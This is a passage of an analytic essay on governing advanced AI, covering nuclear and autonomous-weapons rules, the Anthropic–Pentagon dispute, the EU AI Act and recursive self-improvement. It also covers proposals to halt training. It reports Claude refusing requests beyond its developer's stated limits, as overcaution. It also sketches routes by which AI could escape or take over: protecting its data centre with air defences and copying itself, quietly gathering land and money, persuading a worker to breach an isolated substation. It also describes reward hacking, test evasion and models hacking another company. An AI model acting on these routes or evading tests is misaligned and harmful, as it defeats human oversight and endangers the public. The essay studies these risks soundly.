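Almost everyone accepts external restrictions on nuclear weapons. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) observes that societies rely less on individual conscience as the possible damage grows. They punish theft afterwards, license drivers beforehand, and protect nuclear warheads with physical isolation and verification by several people. Cheng writes that no country relies on having educated the soldiers who guard the warheads. He wants AI restricted in the same way, because controls on permissions don't depend on what is going on inside the system.

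The comparison with nuclear weapons supports keeping AI out of the launch process, but it is less helpful for AI systems in general. A warhead can still deter attacks after decades in storage, but an AI agent is useful only while it acts on something, so its owners can't isolate it as completely without making it useless. States also screen the dispositions of people who work with nuclear weapons, though they don't rely on screening alone.

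States' commitments on launch decisions are political promises. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control of the actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

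The difference matters because an AI system could contribute to a nuclear war without any access to a launch mechanism. If it wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with minutes to respond might order a launch that was formally under human control. The 2024 wording leaves early warning, intelligence analysis and strike planning open to AI. The 2022 wording covers more, but someone still has to decide which of these actions are critical. Neither commitment provides for outside inspection, and a state would be very reluctant to let foreigners examine its command system, so each government checks its own compliance.

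These promises will probably last longer than most external restrictions because governments give up little by keeping them. Leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the launch decision in human hands, and few people would benefit from automating it. So even if the promises last, that is weak evidence that governments would keep AI out of places where it gave them a clear advantage.

### Weapons that choose their targets

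Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they do offer such an advantage. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They work from sensor data and a stored description of the target, so the operator may not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot makes these decisions is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

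The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was revised in January 2023 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike, since a commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. Senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but these officials belong to the organisation that wants the weapons. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. In cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to use the weapons is greatest, the deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the requirements, though not the legal review.

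Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged them to give negotiators one year to draft a binding protocol. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain.

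The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but the experts may not decide whether to propose one until late 2028.

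Many states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and in October 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. But the convention's 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. A large majority can't outvote the few states that are building the weapons, and a treaty without those states would leave most of the risk in place.

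For now, the general law of war applies, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. This law restricts the effects of an attack but does not specify how much of the decision a machine may make. Compliance is also hard to check from outside. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Two drones can look identical when only one needs a pilot's approval to fire, and a software update could add or remove that requirement.

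Even a strict treaty would cover simple automatic weapons that have little to do with the risk of AI misbehaviour. Depending on its wording, it might also miss an AI system that proposes hundreds of targets a day to an officer who approves them all. The officer is formally part of the decision but does little to stop the system's errors from reaching the battlefield.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

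An AI developer can also refuse to supply its system for some military uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this and lost most of its military business. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

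The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one designation unlawful. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk narrowly, in terms of an adversary who might sabotage a system. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate the technology. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did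 not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

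Anthropic set its limits externally by writing them into a contract, and partly internally by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The internal restrictions troubled the court more. The majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that the company might alter the model so that it failed at a task the military considered authorised. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site that sided with the Pentagon, adds that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. These refusals went beyond the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, which illustrates how hard it is to state an internal restriction precisely.

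A contract restrains a customer only if the supplier finds out about a breach and can act on it. A trained refusal takes effect when someone makes the request, and the user can't simply withdraw it. This helps if the worry is a commander who removes safeguards under pressure, but it also gives the commander a reason to buy a different model. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some weapons, but the Pentagon could still use other suppliers' AI in them. A restriction by one developer therefore reduces the overall risk only if the replacement is no more likely to misbehave, or if other developers insist on the same terms.

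Anthropic said it set the limit on weapons because current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, a concern more about mistakes than about the models' motives.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts both AI models and the uses of AI. It prohibits some uses and classes others as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. For most of the high-risk uses the act lists, providers assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate and impose penalties.

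The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their customers do with the models. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Stix and colleagues note that the code counts loss of control among these risks and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The act lets developers choose between changing the model and adding safeguards around it.

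The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under European safety law, such as machinery.

The electricity company's agent maintains software and does not itself protect the grid, so the company might argue that it isn't a "safety component" and that the high-risk duties don't apply. An agent with the same access but a different job description could be subject to those duties. The three steps in the *Playbook* handle this case better because they start from what the agent can access.

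The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because defence is largely a matter for the member states. As a result, one of the broadest AI laws in force covers AI used in power grids but not in military weapons, where misbehaviour could do the most harm.

### Catastrophe without weapons

Many critics think that even if governments kept AI out of every weapon, this would make no difference to whether humanity survives. They argue that if people can eventually stop a misbehaving system, it wasn't capable of ending humanity, however much damage it did first. If people can't stop it, it could obtain weapons by itself at any time.

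Some critics add that an extremely capable system wouldn't need weapons. Humans have driven species to extinction mostly by taking their habitat rather than by hunting them. An AI system that managed companies could pay people to carry out its plans, buy land and gradually crowd out food production, without anyone knowingly working towards a disaster. Launching nuclear weapons might even backfire, since survivors would have good reason to unite and shut the system down.

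Those who would restrict weapons first reasonably reply that weapons can do harm faster than money or influence can. A missile can destroy a city in a day, while economic and social change usually takes months or years. Banks, auditors and governments have time to notice a system that slowly gathers money or influence, and money does harm only when someone spends it. On this view, removing the fastest means of harm gives people a better chance of catching the slower ones. Some defenders go too far and define a weapon as any tool that could serve in an attack. That definition would include a good stock-trading program, and it would turn a proposal to restrict armed robots into one to restrict nearly all technology.

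The dilemma is also flawed, because it treats whether people can stop a system as a fixed property of the system, when this also depends on what the system controls. Engineers might be able to shut down a system within a week if it controlled only office computers. If the same system commanded air defences, it might protect its data centre for long enough to copy itself elsewhere. The outcome would then depend on people having given it weapons that it could never have acquired by itself. In the earlier risk formula, the dilemma assumes that e, the chance of a system getting access that nobody granted, is close to 1 for every dangerous system. That is much more plausible for a vastly superhuman system than for one only somewhat more capable than the people guarding the weapons.

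The objection is more persuasive as a complaint that the list of critical systems is too short. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate several routes to catastrophe, including misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition to deploy. Blocking a necessary step on one route reduces the risk from that route but may leave others open. In one of their cases, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose the ability to take them back. This could happen without a weapon or a sudden disaster, and each transfer might look sensible at the time.

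They are equally demanding of people who predict extinction. Humans live in many places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each. The same applies to the story about companies and land, which assumes that courts, governments and hungry people would do nothing effective for years.

Biology is probably the clearest route to harm that a ban on AI in weapons would miss. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A model could give such help in an ordinary conversation. This evidence concerns misuse, but a misaligned system with persuasive abilities could in principle recruit a person in the same way. Other external restrictions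 can still apply at later steps. Firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and laboratories can control who uses their equipment. Banks, cloud providers and the operators of industrial machinery can similarly control access to their software. Each added control makes the external restrictions more complete, but also more expensive and less like the simple weapons rule that made the approach attractive.

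### Pressure to grant access

The second objection, which Stix and colleagues raise against their own framework, is that people will give AI systems the dangerous access anyway. Restrictions on affordances and permissions also limit what a system can do for its owner, so owners give up more by keeping them as systems become more useful. A company whose competitors save money by relaxing the restrictions, or an army whose enemy reacts faster without them, will find them increasingly hard to justify.

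The *Playbook* expects society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has the abilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. People may create this state by granting access, or a capable system may create it by getting around its limits. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the system's goals. The *Playbook* gives the example of a rare string, "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made some older language models behave strangely. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". Such errors might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, and nobody could prove in advance that they wouldn't. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment in this state is a gamble, and that most paths from it eventually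 lead to loss of control.

The arithmetic behind this conclusion is simple. If each deployment carries an independent chance q of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n deployments is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With the invented value q = 0.001, this comes to about 63% after 1,000 deployments and more than 99% after 5,000. A small constant risk becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough, but the risk need not stay constant. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and people halved it every year after that, the total chance over all time would be only about 2%. Whether disaster is nearly inevitable therefore depends on how fast safeguards improve compared with how fast the systems advance and people give them more access. The *Playbook* does not estimate this.

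The argument also moves too quickly from malfunctions to catastrophe. Large systems malfunction all the time, and most errors do limited damage because nothing directs them towards more. A language model that misdefines a word threatens no one. An error in the breaker software could black out a region, which would be terrible, but the engineers could look for the fault and repair it without opposition. A misaligned agent might hide from them or try to prevent repairs. The worst and most lasting outcomes seem to depend more on misalignment than the *Playbook* allows, and work on a system's goals would be more valuable for preventing them.

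The prediction that access will spread is better supported. The Pentagon treated a supplier's limits as a security risk, the states at Geneva put off deciding on binding rules, and the EU delayed its high-risk duties. These decisions suggest that restrictions come under pressure soon after someone powerful finds them inconvenient, well before AI systems approach the capabilities the *Playbook* warns about. However, none of the decisions by itself gave an AI system new access, and each had other causes.

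Competitive pressure affects some restrictions more than others. The electricity company loses nothing by taking away an email account that its agent never needed, and competition gives it no reason to restore the account. But competition can give it a reason to let the agent install updates. Suppose a neighbouring company lets its agent install repairs without review and fixes faults in minutes instead of hours. Customers and managers will ask why the electricity company is slower. Once the company redefines the agent's task as rapid repair, permission to install updates becomes part of the minimum access the task needs. The company can then grant it without breaking the rule of least privilege, because that rule limits access for a given task and doesn't cover whether an AI system should have the task.

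The company has to decide in the first step, when it classifies the context and may still refuse the deployment. A refusal is easier to keep if reversing it takes time and requires several people to agree. During a storm, a manager can restore a permission in a minute, but connecting a computer to breakers that have no network link takes days of work at the substations, and the storm has usually passed by then.

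## Controlling who carries out further AI research

Engineers who leave a substation without a network link assume that an AI agent can act only through software. A few years later, the developer may offer a version that could persuade a maintenance worker to carry a memory stick into the substation. Whoever decides which AI systems get built next therefore also decides, often without meaning to, how long today's restrictions stay adequate.

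People who want to control AI research may worry about whether humans or AI systems direct it, or about which humans do. Addressing one concern can leave the other unresolved. A government could give all advanced research to one careful laboratory where AI systems then chose most of the experiments. Or every laboratory in the world could keep humans in charge while racing the others to build systems that none of them could restrain.

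### How one generation of AI shapes the next

The classic argument comes from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which Chalmers quotes in *The singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

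Chalmers pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionally more intelligent design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he finds the proportional assumption plausible.

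Even without an intelligence explosion, a system that helps to design its successor can influence the successor's goals as well as its abilities. Chalmers noted that good values may be lost in the process, for instance if a crisis seems to require a powerful new system before there is time to get its values right. As an internal restriction, he suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people could study each generation before the next one existed. He thought this was far from foolproof. It also conflicts with the aims of AI companies, which now want their models to help build the next ones.

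An external control would be easier to apply. Kwon and Casper list the ability to launch training runs among the powers that companies give their internal AI systems, and a company could reserve that permission for people. Large training runs are rare, so approving each one wouldn't wear people down as approving every action does. But a large run depends on thousands of smaller choices about data, rewards and tests. If AI systems made most of those choices and also wrote the summary that the approving manager reads, the manager's approval would add little protection.

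### Whether AI research can feed on itself

People would have to revise their restrictions more often if the generations of AI systems followed one another faster. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they will follow very fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

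In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the dispute measurable by asking when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. AI algorithms are more efficient when they need less computation to train a model to a given level. (The time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.) Let E be the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when this efficiency rises by 1%. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress gradually dies away. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, E is well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find.

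AI research has an additional feedback loop, since better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which can then help to find better algorithms. When Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, the condition for acceleration becomes

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

They put the first term at about 1, assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two neighbouring versions of Anthropic's model, differ by one point.

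The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point.

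However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19, or 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them call their own estimates "very loose".

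A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop. In one deliberately extreme model in the paper, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that capability stays at T² until someone adds more chips. If reality resembles this model, whoever controls the chips controls the pace of research, however clever the researchers are, and this would favor external restriction.

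In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) start from a later stage and find a more dramatic result. They run a simple simulation in which AI has already taken over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. The two papers, which share Halperin as an author, are compatible because the loop can be too weak today and still be strong enough after full automation.

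Cunningham and colleagues also expect any acceleration would probably come first in skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. This would not reassure the electricity company, because most of the restrictions on its agent are software.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the company rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement), devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means it does large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than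 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Nobody outside the company has the records needed to repeat the exercise. The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in ability, since a small improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

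The 26% figure measures who carries out the research more than who directs it, because at AL4 a person still chooses the task. Anthropic also has some evidence about how well its models could direct research. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. But The Decoder reports that the comparison used 129 cases in which the researchers had taken a detour. Because people had already chosen badly in those cases, the result is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

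OpenAI describes its progress by the level of work its system can do, while Anthropic's index measures the share of work that AI does, so neither figure can be converted into the other. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is the only source for its own measurements.

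Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there spent close to nothing on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the model was changing how OpenAI did research before any rule about public release could have applied to it. The chart shows how much researchers use the agents, but not how much their research improved.

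Outside analysts have tried to estimate the actual benefit. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' output, assuming the code was no worse or wordier than before. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, warns that staff surveys about such gains are hard to calibrate. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

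The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint on Anthropic's work. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and about 50 go to people, according to Raj. When human review is the slowest step, a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to automate it. Human direction of research is therefore likely to weaken gradually, through many choices made to save time, unless someone protects particular decisions from that pressure.

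### An agreement to limit training and research

The most complete plan for deciding who may advance AI, and how far, comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the most dangerous work everywhere, including at home.

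The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

To check compliance, governments would track the specialised chips that large training runs require. Few firms make these chips, and a leading model needs thousands of them. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use and tips from insiders. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the sites until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips.

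Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what now needs 10²⁴, and someone could train a system that the coalition had meant to ban without even needing approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold.

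Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers doing permitted training would be allowed to use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

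The plan's limit on computation is much easier to enforce than its restriction on research. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is precise, and data centres full of chips are hard to hide. But "research that advances toward artificial superintelligence" is open to interpretation, and a researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips. Testing the method at scale would require chips, which inspectors might detect, but each gain in efficiency reduces the number needed. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary.

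The plan also has to come early. Its limits apply to training, and Scher and colleagues warn that these won't be enough once a system exists that can substantially automate AI research. People could run such a system on permitted chips to look for more efficient algorithms. The coalition would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this point is closer than it was when Scher and colleagues published the first version of their plan in 2025, though they don't show that it has arrived.

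The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would want years of success at alignment before lifting it, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the halt despite its drawbacks. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they suggest beginning with measures that build trust between governments. Judged by what people will actually do, the full agreement is not tractable at present, though its first stages might be.

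### Calls to slow down

Some AI companies have asked for a less drastic form of coordination. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, called for a way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together and to verify that the others had done so. According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that one laboratory's pause would only change who leads.

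Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for government regulation and a broader slowdown by the industry, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favoured a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would manage it safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

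Altman and Huang's position faces the problem Anthropic identified in June. Each company may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it can't see what its rivals are training, and it falls behind if it slows down and they don't.

Anthropic has unilaterally committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. The evaluators can't stop a training run, but they can tell people outside that it is happening. Regulators don't have this access today, so the measure would be a real change, and it costs far less than a halt. It would also make a later agreement easier, because no company or state will pause for long if it has only a rival's word that the rival has paused too.

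Who controls research also affects what gets studied. Raj reports that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Safety research often needs less computing power than training a large model, so these shares understate the effort. A company could change them on its own, without a treaty.

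### Rivals and rogue projects

The usual objection to any of these limits is that someone else will continue the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

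Concern about foreign rivals has long discouraged restraint in developing AI. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion at West Point, the American military academy, before his 2010 paper, cadets and staff agreed that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI. They thought holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

The objection shows that a pause by one developer would be brief, but a brief pause can still be useful. Six months could be enough to repair a known weakness in a monitoring system, or for the electricity company to replace a safeguard that the next model would defeat, but it is far too short to develop a new science of alignment. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether the developer has a specific piece of work to finish, since a developer that pauses without one only loses its lead.

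Openly released models are harder to restrain, because anyone can download their weights and nobody can recall the copies. Training DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took an estimated 5 × 10²⁴. At the usual rate of progress, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations after about 15 months. So an agreement with this limit could slow the creation of more capable systems, but it couldn't eliminate the ones that already exist.

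Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested having an AI system do the enforcement. His "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than any human and would watch for and prevent further attempts to build such systems until people understood the risks better. In his reply to commentaries on *The singularity*, Chalmers objected that an AI Nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time its builders had finished, someone would probably have built an ordinary system one level higher in intelligence, making the nanny obsolete. An enormous worldwide project might stay ahead, but a single breakaway group could still ruin the plan before it was complete. Chalmers nevertheless thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

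Goertzel's proposal would also make control over research depend entirely on the nanny's internal design. People would have to trust its goals before letting it police everyone else, and if they knew how to build a system that trustworthy, they would have solved much of the problem it was meant to give them time to solve.

Chalmers's point about a breakaway group also applies to human enforcement, but it is less decisive than it seems. He notes in the original paper that other advanced systems might restrain a system determined to build ever more intelligent successors, as long as it wasn't the first of its kind. A rogue project that lags behind everyone else is a more familiar danger. A halt changes this, because a project that defies it only has to overtake systems that are no longer being improved, and then no stronger system exists to restrain it. Scher and colleagues rely on tracking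 chips and, if necessary, on sanctions or stronger action to stop such a project in time. They concede that this time could be short, because their plan leaves the world's chips in existence.

Such enforcement would give a few governments a great deal of power. The agreement begins with an executive council of two states, which would monitor computing centres and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. But this danger arises only if those people know how to make a superintelligence obey them, which Scher and colleagues think nobody is on course to learn. If they are right, the main danger of continuing without an agreement is extinction, and the comparison does little to support their case. The reply is more persuasive to people who are more hopeful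 about alignment. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that in a self-sustaining acceleration, a small technical lead could grow into a large difference in power between companies or states.

Some forms of control concentrate power less than others. Outside evaluators and published measurements spread knowledge about AI research to more people, whereas licensing restricts the research itself to a few. This is a reason to try outside evaluation and published measurements before licensing, and they are also easier.

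### Harm before release

Most safety law rests on the assumption that a product becomes dangerous when people start using it. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, so a regulator can inspect the finished car before deciding whether to allow its sale. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) argues that this approach fails for advanced AI in two ways.

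First, inspecting the finished system may not reveal how it will behave, even if the system isn't very intelligent. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In another experiment, a researcher tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing while in it.

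Second, an AI system can do harm while its developers are still building or testing it. Unlike a car in a factory, which can't reach the road by itself, a system in training may have access to tools, a network and people it could persuade. The product-safety approach prevents harm by giving influence only to systems that have passed inspection. Korzekwa points out that this misses the central worry about advanced AI, that a system may seek influence nobody gave it. His examples came mostly from small experiments and games, but by September 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

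Korzekwa thinks product-style rules could still form part of a wider policy, particularly early on. The electricity company, for example, would benefit from having its agent tested before sale. But a test before sale comes too late for internal deployment, when the developer is already using the system itself.

A rule that applies before a system is finished has to depend on something that already exists, such as the plan for a training run of a certain size. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a developer would need approval before starting a large run. The approving authority couldn't know what the model would be able to do, so it would sometimes block harmless projects and approve dangerous ones. A developer can correct some of the mistaken approvals by testing the model at intervals during training and stopping if it shows a dangerous ability, as long as whoever makes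 that decision is free to write off the money already spent.

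## Restricting the internal design

A developer that finds a dangerous tendency halfway through training can abandon the model, or it can try to train the tendency out and carry on, which is usually cheaper. If the training works, the electricity company gets an agent that leaves failing tests alone on any machine, including machines where nobody set the permissions. However, it is hard to find out whether the training has worked.

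### What Chalmers's designs would require

Chalmers considered four main ways to restrict an AI internally. One was to build a system that answers questions or performs set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first step but not a lasting solution, because someone would eventually build autonomous systems. A trained model has no separate goals component that a developer could leave out. Pre-training teaches it to continue text written by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving results, so a developer who wanted a model without goals would have to change both stages.

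Another option was to choose the system's values. A trained network contains no editable formula for its values, so its developer has to reward good behaviour and hope that it comes from the intended values. Deciding on the values is also hard. Chalmers pointed out that an AI built to fulfil human values might do so by changing what people value, and that if a powerful system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to people, we couldn't expect people to survive in the long run.

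The most ambitious idea was to prove that a system has benign values and that every system it builds will have them too. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first advanced AI, but he kept it as an ideal. Engineers can prove that a small controller never closes two particular breakers at once, but they can't prove that a large model is benign, because they have no mathematical definition of "benign" and no way to deduce how a model with billions of weights will respond to every possible input.

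Chalmers's last option, an aversion to creating further systems, would require a model to recognise the work it is meant to avoid. An agent asked to tidy a data file may be unable to tell whether the file will help train its successor.

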